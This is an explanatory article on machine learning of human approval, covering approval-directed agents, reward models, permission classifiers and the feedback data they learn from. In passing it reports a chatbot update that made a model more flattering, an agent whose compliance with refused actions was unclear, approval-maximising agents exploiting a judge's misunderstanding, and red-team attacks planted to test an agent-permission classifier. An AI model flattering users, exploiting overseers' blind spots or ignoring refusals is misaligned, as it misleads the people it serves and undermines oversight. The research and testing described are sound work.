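# Machine learning of human approval and the prediction of human reactions to AI actions

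## What it means to predict human approval

Predicting human approval means estimating how a person would judge an action before anyone takes it. Developers do this by training a machine learning model on records of how people judged earlier actions. The task matters mostly for AI agents, which send email, edit files or spend money on a user's behalf. Nobody can list in advance every action a user would accept, so an agent that works without constant supervision has to estimate what the user would approve. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, have also proposed building systems that act on predicted approval instead of goals of their own.

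A developer who wants to predict a person's approval has to decide which judgment to predict, because the same person can sincerely give different answers about the same proposal, depending on when she is asked and what she knows. Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to her computer to "tidy my project folder," and it proposes to permanently delete a subfolder of old drafts. If the assistant asks while she is busy, she will probably say yes, since old drafts are clutter. If she first spends twenty minutes reading them, she may find the only copy of a chapter that she cut last year and still hopes to use, and say no. If the drafts are deleted, her opinion a month later depends on what has happened since. She may be content because she never missed them, or furious because her editor has asked for the chapter.

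Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a machine-learning project, studies the difference between a person's first answer to a question and the answer they give after spending time and resources on it. Its example is Mitt Romney's claim, in a 2012 interview, that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state government and not merely slowed its growth. A reader can guess immediately whether the claim is true, but would probably need to do some research to be confident. Similarly, a doctor can form a first impression quickly, but advice based on a thorough examination takes longer.

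In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an agent might choose its actions by predicted approval. In his proposal, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a person named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur, who estimates the rating Hugh would give each action "if he considered it at length". One version allows Hugh a few hours. Christiano preferred this to unlimited reflection because thinking for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities, or even persuade him that he lives in a simulation, and because short periods are easier to predict. But hardly anybody spends hours deciding whether to delete one folder, so Arthur mostly has to predict judgments that Hugh never makes, and records of such lengthy judgments are scarce.

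### The predictor as a function

*Approval*, in the sense that matters for these systems, is a person's judgment that an agent should take an action, or was right to take it. The *judge* is the person whose approval the developer records or predicts, whether a user, a paid rater or a supervisor. An *approval predictor* is a model that takes a situation and a proposed action and estimates how a judge would react:

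f(situation, action, judge) → a probability or a score

In the folder example, the situation includes the instruction, the list of files and whether a backup exists. The action is permanent deletion. The judge is the user, together with the conditions under which she judges, such as how long she looks and what she knows. The function has no single correct value unless those conditions are specified, because a predictor can correctly return 0.9 for the user after a glance and 0.2 for the same user after twenty minutes of reading.

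Earlier formulations had only two inputs. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes TAMER, a method for training software agents by human feedback, in terms of a function h: S × A → {−1, 0, 1}. S is the set of states the agent can be in, A is the set of its actions, and the output is negative, neutral or positive feedback. Two inputs are enough when one trainer teaches one agent. A model that learns from some people and serves others also needs the person judging as an input. Otherwise, it predicts something like the average feedback of the people who supplied the data.

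A score only ranks actions against one another, so 3.1 ranks above 1.7 but neither number means anything alone. A probability is ambiguous, as the Allen Institute for AI points out in its work on predicting who people think is in the wrong in an anecdote. A probability of 0.72 for a verdict may be an estimate that 72% of people share it, or it may reflect the model's uncertainty. In the folder example, 0.72 could mean that 72 in 100 users would agree to the deletion, or that practically all users would give the same answer and the model cannot predict which. An assistant could remove the second kind of doubt by opening the drafts, but it would have to learn more about this particular user to remove the first.

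### Approval, outcomes and other reactions

Approval of an action differs from the value of its outcome. In Christiano's chess example, an optimal player makes good moves, while Arthur, who acts on Hugh's approval, makes moves that Hugh thinks are good. Arthur plays a move only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his play is limited by the weaker of the two.

Still, approval carries information about outcomes. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) argues that human feedback can teach an agent faster than a score that arrives only at the end of a task, because a person watching the agent has some idea of the long-term effects of its actions and takes them into account in each reward. It adds that people evaluate imperfectly because their reasoning is limited and they get tired. On this view, an approval is a quick, fallible forecast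 of the outcome. It also reflects things other than forecasts. The user may object to a permanent deletion she wasn't asked about, even if every file in the folder was worthless, because she wants to be asked.

A *reaction* is any response a person has to an action, including approval, refusal, complaint, correction and a changed opinion. Some reactions are not statements. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) investigated whether an agent could learn from its trainer's facial expressions by treating them as reward. A developer can often record such signals more easily than considered judgments, but has to work out what they indicate. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deliberately made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback decreased. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agent performed worse. A model that predicted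 only the amount of feedback would have rated the bad behaviour as a success. Similarly, a user who says nothing after an AI assistant deletes her drafts may be satisfied, or may not have noticed.

### Foresight and hindsight

A judge gives *foresight approval* before she knows the consequences of an action and *hindsight approval* once she knows them. The user's answers today, hasty or careful, are foresight approval, while her answer a month later is hindsight approval if she knows the consequences by then.

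Whether approval counts as foresight or hindsight depends on what the judge knows about the action's consequences, not on when the judge reacts. Broekens (2011) writes that robots that learn from people use feedback "after the fact", as information about whether a past action was appropriate. But a trainer who praises a robot two seconds after it moves usually does so before anyone can tell where the move will lead, so the praise is still foresight approval.

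A judge with hindsight knows more, but Christiano's example of a bridge shows that whether hindsight is the better standard depends on how the judge uses the scale. Arthur is considering whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to everything else, Arthur's expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off the bridge. He therefore drives across, although hardly anyone would accept a 1% risk of death to avoid a detour.

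Christiano gives two remedies and suggests that Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate the decision *ex ante*, by what Arthur knew at the time, and rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or he can rate the outcome, giving a very bad rating for a collapse and only a small penalty for needless caution. Suppose the bridge has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and a collapse earns 0, a safe crossing 1, a justified detour 1 and a needless detour d. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99, and the detour has 0.01 + 0.99d. The detour wins only if d is above roughly 0.99, so the penalty for needless caution must be at most about a hundredth of the penalty for a collapse.

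Suppose an AI permanently deletes folders of old drafts, and one folder in a hundred contains something irreplaceable. If users are asked a month later only whether the deletion was right, yes or no, about 99 will say yes for every one who says no. A predictor fitted to those answers would accurately give deletion a 0.99 probability of approval, but that is a poor reason to delete, because the answers don't record how much the unhappy user lost.

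### What the prediction is for

Developers use approval predictors in three ways. A *permission classifier* decides whether to let the assistant's deletion run, block it, or send it to the user. A predictor can also choose the action. An *approval-directed agent* would compare deleting the drafts with archiving them or leaving them alone, and do whatever it expected its judge to rate highest. Finally, a predictor can serve as a *reward model*, which provides the training signal for another AI system and so has its effect before the assistant works on anyone's project folder. One model can do more than one of these jobs. Christiano describes a function he had written to pick between two methods in a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his answer. The program could then have used that model to decide when to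 use A, when to use B and when to ask him for more examples.

### From praise to reward models

The practice predates the proposal, since Broekens cites work on robots and feedback going back to 1999. Knox and Stone (2008) set out the method already mentioned, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Its distinctive step was to predict the trainer's feedback. According to the abstract in Peter Stone's *Selected Publications*, a TAMER agent builds a model of the human's reinforcement and chooses the actions it expects the human to reinforce most. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), people spent about fifteen minutes training a program to play Tetris. Knox, Stone and Breazeal applied the method to a physical robot in 2013, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*.

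Christiano's proposal applied the idea, previously used to teach skills, to governing a powerful agent. He announced it, along with other write-ups, in the LessWrong post *Recent AI safety work*, as a way to build useful agents without goals. A reader asked how an approval-directed agent would differ from a computer copy of Hugh, the person whose approval it predicts. The reply was that the agent need not simulate a person any more than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. It only predicts which actions the person would approve of, and because it can do this well or badly, according to the reply, one could build such a system now.

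Another reader took up the practical side. The forum user SteveG, in *All of SteveG's Comments + Replies*, argued that existing machine learning could already predict whether a person or an organisation would approve of an action, first in test cases and then in limited circumstances. His comment answers Christiano's announcement, and so dates from 2014 at the earliest. Since approval is a yes or a no, he suggested logistic regression, a standard statistical method, or methods built on decision trees. Logistic regression describes each past action by some features x₁, …, xₙ and fits weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b so that

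P(approval) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

comes as close as possible to the recorded approvals and rejections. One feature might be whether a deletion is permanent, another how long ago the user last opened the file. SteveG compared this to predicting a purchase online, and thought that people would find such forecasts useful well before anyone relied on them to select an AI's motivations. For data he suggested a large database of approved and disapproved actions, or thousands of invented scenarios put to people with a reputation for good moral reasoning. The model could then learn whether an action is approvable "and by whom".

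He was largely right about the method. Developers build reward models by fitting a close relative of logistic regression to people's choices between two pieces of behaviour. Choosing the features was harder. A file's age and size do not show that it holds the only copy of a chapter, and a predictor without that information cannot distinguish the careful user's refusal from the hasty user's consent.

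Reward models in their present form date from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano among them, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which looked better. The agent then learned Atari games from a model of those choices, without access to the score. *Deep TAMER*, also from 2017, extended TAMER to an Atari bowling game. Nine people each trained an agent for fifteen minutes, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score. Evidently people can approve of better play than they can produce. The limit in Christiano's chess example is therefore Hugh's ability to judge a move, which may exceed his ability to play. OpenAI later applied reward models to text summaries and then to its chatbots, and other developers did the same.

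### Two ways of being wrong

An approval predictor can be accurate even when the approval it predicts is a mistake. Suppose the assistant predicts with 95% confidence that the busy user will agree to the deletion. She agrees, so the prediction was right, but she loses the chapter. Christiano worried about a worse case, in which Hugh rates some actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that maximises his approval finds those actions.

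The prediction can also differ from the user's actual judgment. Perhaps this user never throws away a draft and would have refused at any time of day, but the model returned 95% because most people in its training data delete theirs.

These errors need different remedies. Asking before acting protects the user who keeps everything, who will say no, but the busy user will say yes and still lose her chapter. A developer who checks predictions against fresh answers will also catch the first error, and can usually reduce it by collecting more answers from the same user. But that check counts the busy user's case as a success, and more of her hasty answers would only make the model better at reproducing her mistake. To discover the mistake, the developer needs her to judge the action more slowly, with more information or after the fact. The errors can even cancel out, as when a model wrongly predicts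 that the busy user will refuse, and the assistant leaves the folder alone.

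## What people are asked, and what their answers record

Lengthy judgments of the kind Christiano had in mind are scarce, so developers train approval predictors on evidence that is easier to collect, such as a choice between two options, a click on "allow" or a complaint typed a minute later. The meaning of such an answer depends on the question. If the assistant in the folder example asks its user whether to archive or delete her old drafts, she will probably choose archiving, even if she would rather it left the folder alone.

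### Comparisons

In the 2017 study mentioned earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robot tasks. They read a description of the task in a sentence or two, then chose the better clip, said the two were equally good, or said they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the pairs that people could not compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers collected 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

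A comparison only ranks two actions, so an assistant cannot learn from comparisons alone whether either is acceptable. People also make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. The agent that learned Q*bert from human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of that game lasting only a second or two are hard to judge.

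The instructions matter too. For a simulated robot called Ant, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The robot learned better from their answers than from answers computed from the task's true score. Part of what the predictor learned there apparently came from the wording of the question.

### Ratings and the COACH experiment

A numerical rating also records how good or bad an action seemed, but people rate against a standard that can change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They recruited people online to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider whose labels included a mild electric shock, "do nothing" and treats. The researchers coded the slider's position from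 −50 to +50.

The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the roundabout route, and the researchers compared the trainers' ratings of its first step.

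All the trainers were therefore rating the same step in the same place. The median rating was +24 for a dog that had been bad, −23.5 for one that had been alright and −18 for one that had been good. Trainers tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. But some must have punished the formerly bad dogs too, because the mean rating for those dogs was only 9.8, which is too low for a median of 24 if no ratings were negative.

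MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving as usual afterwards, while V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the walk through the green squares is worth 0, the roundabout route 6 and the shortest route 10. The roundabout route then has an advantage of +6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and −4 for a good one. This fits the ratings given to the bad and good dogs. But the trainers of alright dogs, who should have been indifferent, gave clearly negative ratings, perhaps because they were losing patience with a dog that did not improve.

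Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each rating as an estimate of the advantage, so any positive rating makes the action more likely. TAMER treats ratings as measurements of a fixed quantity, so a positive rating can make the action less likely. The researchers used a rapid burst of rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one reward for this, and it then drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and lowered its estimate for staying.

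One of the researchers used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three types of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

An approval predictor therefore needs the agent's recent behaviour as part of the situation. A user whose last assistant deleted files without asking may be pleased with one that only archives them, while a user whose assistant has always asked first may complain about the same thing. Ratings of mediocre actions collected while an agent is behaving badly will overstate how much people approve of such actions later.

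Ratings also arrive late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took 6 to 24 actions during that delay, and the software had to estimate which of them the trainer was rating.

### Approve or deny

An agent that asks permission produces labelled data as a by-product. It asks the user whether it may run a particular command or change a particular file now. The developer gets the answers for free, but each request interrupts the user, and many users save time by answering without looking closely.

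Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A log would not distinguish between their approvals. They warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. The same doubt applies to the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for its coding agent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

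Users who read a prompt carefully may still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

A denial is just as hard to interpret. A user who refuses a permanent deletion may want the assistant to move the drafts to the bin instead, or to leave them alone. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests while debugging. The agent then continued with a different approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it complied with the refusals.

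People may also refuse a good proposal because it is too much work to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, describe this with a formula:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)])

Here σ is the curve used in logistic regression. ΔV is how much the user thinks the proposal would improve matters, d is how far it departs from the present state, and g(d) is the burden of checking a change of that size. The constant ρ measures how strongly that burden deters her, and κ measures how decisively she responds. With κ = 1, a sweeping change with a gain of 4 and a checking penalty of 5 has a 27% chance of acceptance. A small change with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 2 has the same chance, so one refusal is not enough to tell whether a proposal was poor or was good but hard to check. The model is theoretical, and the paper tests it only in simulations.

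How often users reject a request also depends heavily on what the agent submits for approval. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in its collection of almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Leaving planning mode made up 0.1% of the agents' actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. Users probably consider plans more carefully because a plan explains what the agent is trying to do before there is any work to throw away.

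### Written scenarios

Researchers can also describe an action and ask people to judge it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through an imaginary day with an assistant that sorted their email, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. The day contained 18 actions, and the study took about 15 minutes. Some participants allowed or denied each action. Others answered only when the assistant was unsure, or set standing rules first. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the request.

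Scenarios are easy to produce and can include actions that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. However, participants don't risk losing a file by answering carelessly, and these participants had just read a request to answer carefully. The writer of a scenario also decides which facts participants see. A description that mentions "the only copy of a chapter" gives them the fact that the busy user in the folder example did not know.

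### Thumbs, edits and the next message

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate a response only as good or bad. Rating is optional, takes one click, and applies to the whole response. A user who clicks thumbs-down after the assistant archives her drafts may object to the archiving or to a long-winded report about it. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added thumbs data as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, but suspects that it and several other changes together made the model more likely to flatter users.

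Edits show what people do with an agent's work. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 59.4% of agent-written code in the version they saved and deleted about 30%. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in any form, so users were usually not just rewriting the same idea elsewhere. Survival is harder to interpret. In sessions where the agent had written practically all the code, users kept 65% of it, either because it was better or because they checked it less.

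A user's next message often contains a judgment of the last answer too. Someone who asks the assistant to label the axes of a chart implies that the first chart was not good enough. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 chatbot conversations. More than half of those turns contained feedback, and positive feedback was rare. Some of the praise came from users who had persuaded the chatbot to do something harmful, so a developer who rewards whatever users praise would also reward the harmful behaviour.

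Feedback of this kind takes no extra effort from the user, but it is hard to detect automatically. When the researchers used a language model to sort all the turns into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback, it was right 55.4% of the time. They also used the content of complaints to produce better answers and trained a model on those answers. The training helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

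Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages altogether. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes. Their method computes these probabilities twice for an answer, the second time with the user's next message in view, and gives each word a score:

score = log P(word | conversation, next message) − log P(word | conversation)

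Training then makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the model had seen the complaint first, it would have been less likely to write the extra words, so they get negative scores. An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

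The researchers trained a model on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its win rate on a general test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

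*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that logs its interactions with a developer and uses the logs to train a small classifier, which helps the agent decide when to check in with that developer.

### Faces and the EMPATHIC experiment

People also react without addressing the agent. In the study of facial feedback described earlier, the trainers knew they were teaching, but Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Seventeen people watched a simulated bus that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid them in proportion to the bus's earnings so that they would care what happened.

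The researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. Six of them watched the recordings alongside the game, with its objects disguised, and ranked the three kinds of object by value. Five did better than chance, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from facial movements and head motion which of the three events had just occurred. On new recordings of the same people, its rankings were significantly better than chance.

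In a live test with ten new people, the bus adjusted its behaviour to their facial expressions as it drove. It earned more than a randomly moving bus in nine of the ten sessions. The network also transferred to a robot sorting rubbish. The researchers averaged the network's scores over the participants and used them to rank eight of the robot's movements. This ranking correlated at 0.70 with the correct one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

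These results show that facial expressions carry some information about how well an agent is doing. However, the network learned to recognise good and bad events, which is not quite the same as recognising approval. The participants also sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch, whereas a user at an ordinary desk may frown at an email while the assistant is archiving her drafts. Even a smile directed at the agent is ambiguous, because people smile from frustration as well as satisfaction.

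### The actions and people that are missing

People can judge only the actions that an agent proposes. If an assistant never offers to delete anything permanently, its logs contain no judgments of permanent deletion, and a predictor trained on them must extrapolate from other actions. Users' settings remove further cases. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that allow certain commands to run without a prompt. The 3% rejection rate therefore covers only the prompts that still appear.

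Feedback also leaves out users who don't respond. Suppose an assistant archives folders for 1,000 users, 900 of them content and 100 annoyed. If 1% of the content users and 20% of the annoyed ones rate the action, the developer receives 9 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, and might conclude that most users object. Dividing each count by its response rate recovers the true numbers, but the developer can learn those rates only by finding out what the silent users think.

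Conversation logs don't record the reactions of users who leave without responding. Kleine Buening and colleagues started from roughly 20,000 conversations, but their method could not learn from about 6,000 of them because they ended after one reply. Some of those users presumably had what they wanted, and others had given up.

Abandoned work can go unrecorded in the same way. The developers in SWE-chat chose to install a logging tool, which keeps a session only if the user saves some of the resulting work. *AgentLogs* (2026), a larger collection of agent logs from GitHub, argues that this biases SWE-chat towards successful outcomes. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if missing, abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, the average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

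### How many cases a developer needs

A permission classifier's most dangerous error is a *false negative*, which means letting through an action it should have stopped. If a classifier misses 1% of such actions, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So a developer who tests about 300 actions that the classifier should stop, and sees no misses, can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

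Collecting those cases takes a long time when users reject few prompts. If they reject 3%, a developer needs about 10,000 logged prompts to get 299 rejections. A user who answers 100 prompts a day would need more than three months to supply them. If the classifier misses one case, the developer needs 473 rejections to support the same claim, or nearly 16,000 prompts. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 rejections, or 100,000 prompts.

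A good classifier can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a miss. *False positives*, acceptable actions that the classifier blocks, are much easier to study, because about 310 logged prompts are enough to supply 300 approved actions.

The calculation relies on the unsafe assumptions that users reject exactly the actions they should and that the cases are independent. Harmful actions that inattentive users approved are missing from the 299, and ten nearly identical commands from one user give the developer little more information than one.

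### Chosen and invented cases

A developer who cannot wait for 10,000 prompts can choose which cases people judge. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors on different samples of people's answers, then asked people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. This should save effort, because an answer that every predictor already gets right adds little information. On some tasks it made the agent perform worse, and the researchers call disagreement between predictors a crude measure of uncertainty.

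Zhu and colleagues show that the most useful question may be one the user will probably answer with a no. In their worked example, the user has an even chance of accepting a proposal at distance 2 from the present state. Her answers reveal the most about how much the burden of checking deters her when the distance is about 3, where she accepts only about 17% of proposals. Nearby proposals reveal little because they are easy to check, and very distant ones reveal little because she rejects them almost regardless of how much checking deters her. An assistant that collected data this way would learn faster but annoy its user, and she would look harder to please in its logs than she is.

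Developers can also invent cases. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt in each session to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers refused it. A planted case like this has a known right answer, so it can expose mistaken approvals that look normal in a log. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic's improved classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

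Invented cases also change how common refusals are in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, and the model gives a new action an 80% chance of being unacceptable, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 3% of real actions are unacceptable, the developer has to multiply those odds by 3/97, which lowers the chance to about 11%. This correction works only if the invented actions of each kind resemble the real ones. The developer still needs ordinary logs to check this, even though few of the prompts in them end in a refusal.

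## Fitting a model that predicts approval

Suppose a developer has used logistic regression, the method SteveG suggested, to fit a model to users' answers about tidying project folders. The model adds up points for and against an action, using two features:

r = 3.5 − 2.0 × irreversible − 1.5 × unrequested

Each feature is 1 if it applies to the action and 0 if it does not. The logistic curve, written σ, then converts the score r into a probability:

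P(approval) = σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r)

If the user asks the assistant to archive her drafts, archiving them has a score of 3.5 and a 97% chance of approval. Permanently deleting them has a score of 1.5 and an 82% chance if she asks for it, and a score of 0 and a 50% chance if she doesn't. The developer still has to decide whether "tidy my project folder" counts as asking for a deletion. The predicted chance of approval is 82% if it does and 50% if it doesn't.

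The score is the logarithm of the odds of approval, so leaving out the request always divides the odds by about 4.5. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. For a reversible action, the probability of approval drops by 9 points, from 97% to 88%, while for an irreversible one it drops by 32.

To find the three numbers in the formula, the developer looks for the values that minimise the *cross-entropy loss* over N recorded answers:

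L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of approval, and y is 1 if the user approved and 0 if she refused. When the model predicts a 97% chance of approval, an approval adds about 0.03 to the sum and a refusal adds about 3.5, so confident mistakes raise the sum a lot. The software starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them in small steps to lower the sum. Each answer moves the score of its action by an amount proportional to y − p, which is +0.03 for an approval and −0.97 for a refusal. These changes cancel out when users refuse 3 such actions in 100. At the minimum, the model's average prediction for the training data therefore equals the share of actions that people approved.

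Adding up points is too simple for some judgments. Users might not mind an unrequested change they can undo but strongly object to one they can't. The formula above can't express this unless the developer adds a third feature for the combination. Decision trees and neural networks can learn such combinations from the data.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons need a different formula, because they don't record whether either option is acceptable. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a positive strength and assumes that people choose between two options in proportion to their strengths. If option A has strength a and option B has strength b, people choose A with probability a / (a + b). Writing each strength as e raised to a score keeps it positive, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A)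 gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the logistic curve again, applied to the difference between two scores. If archiving has a score of 2.0 and deletion 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that users will choose archiving 82% of the time. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.20 when a user chooses archiving and 1.70 when they choose deletion.

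Rankings of language models often use the same formula with a different unit. In *DSArena* (2026), where users choose between data-analysis reports written by different models, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 133.1 points. This lead corresponds to odds of about 2.15 to 1, or a 68% chance that a user prefers Claude Opus 5's report.

Only differences between scores affect these predictions. Scores of −3.0 and −4.5 fit the answers as well as 2.0 and 0.5, so no score marks the point at which an action becomes acceptable. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero for this reason. An assistant can still use such scores to choose between archiving and deleting, but a permission classifier cannot use them to decide whether to allow either. If people compare only actions in the same situation, the scores for each situation also have their own arbitrary level,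 so a score of 1.2 for deleting drafts in one situation cannot be compared with a score of 1.2 for emailing an editor in another.

A developer can give the scores a zero point by including "do nothing" among the options. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) notes that accepting a suggestion can count as preferring it to no suggestion. If doing nothing always scores 0, the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers an action to doing nothing is σ(r(action)), as in ordinary logistic regression. Yes-or-no answers can therefore set the zero point of a scale learned mostly from comparisons.

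The formula also assumes that people's preferences are consistent. If 82% of choices favour archiving over deletion, and 82% favour deletion over emailing the drafts to a colleague, the model has to predict that 95% will favour archiving over emailing. If real answers don't follow this pattern, no set of scores can reproduce them.

### The 2017 reward models

Reinforcement learning can take millions of steps, far too many for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on people's preferences and used its predictions as the reward. While the agent acted and learned to earn more predicted reward, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the network kept training on all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

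The network predicted a reward for every step, and the score of a clip was the sum of these rewards. People judged only whole clips, so the network had to learn from many comparisons which moments made a clip good or bad. The researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which changed the formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A to 0.05 + 0.9σ(r(A) − r(B)). This probability stays between 5% and 95%, so one careless answer about an obvious pair cannot add a very large loss and distort the scores.

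With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched robots that learned from the true score. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. One simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no programmed score, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

### Language models as approval predictors

Developers now usually build approval predictors from language models, which have already learned from text what a permanent deletion is. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) divides current reward models into those that output a score, those trained to write a judgment, and general models that follow a prompt.

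To build the scoring kind, a developer removes the part of the language model that chooses the next word and replaces it with one that outputs a single number. The model reads a description of the situation and the action and represents it internally as a long list of numbers, h. The new part multiplies each of these by a weight and adds the results:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

This is much like the formula for the project folder, except that the language model supplies the features. The developer no longer has to anticipate that "the only copy of a chapter" might matter, but the description still has to contain that fact.

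The second kind writes out an analysis of the action before giving its verdict. In training, the model attempts many analyses of the same case and learns to favour those that end in the recorded answer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared these reasoning judges with judges that gave only a verdict. They first trained a large model on Reddit votes for short stories, then trained smaller judges to imitate it. The large model agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. One reasoning judge matched the large model's choices 60.0% of the time before training and 83.2% afterwards. At every size, reasoning judges matched those choices more often than verdict-only judges did.

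When the same judges served as reward models for story-writing systems, the order mostly reversed. In seven of eight matched settings, the large model gave higher peak ratings to stories from systems trained with verdict-only judges. No people rated these stories. The reasoning and verdict-only judges also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, the judge that is most accurate on a fixed test may not be the best reward model.

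The third kind needs no recorded answers. The developer writes a policy, such as "block permanent deletions unless the user named the files", and gives it to a general language model along with the proposed action. This approach is convenient for a permission classifier because the developer can change the policy in a minute. However, the policy reflects what the developer thinks users would approve, so someone still has to compare the model's verdicts with users' own to check whether they agree. Prompted models are also sensitive to presentation. The order of two options can affect which one the model chooses, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents every pair twice, once in each order.

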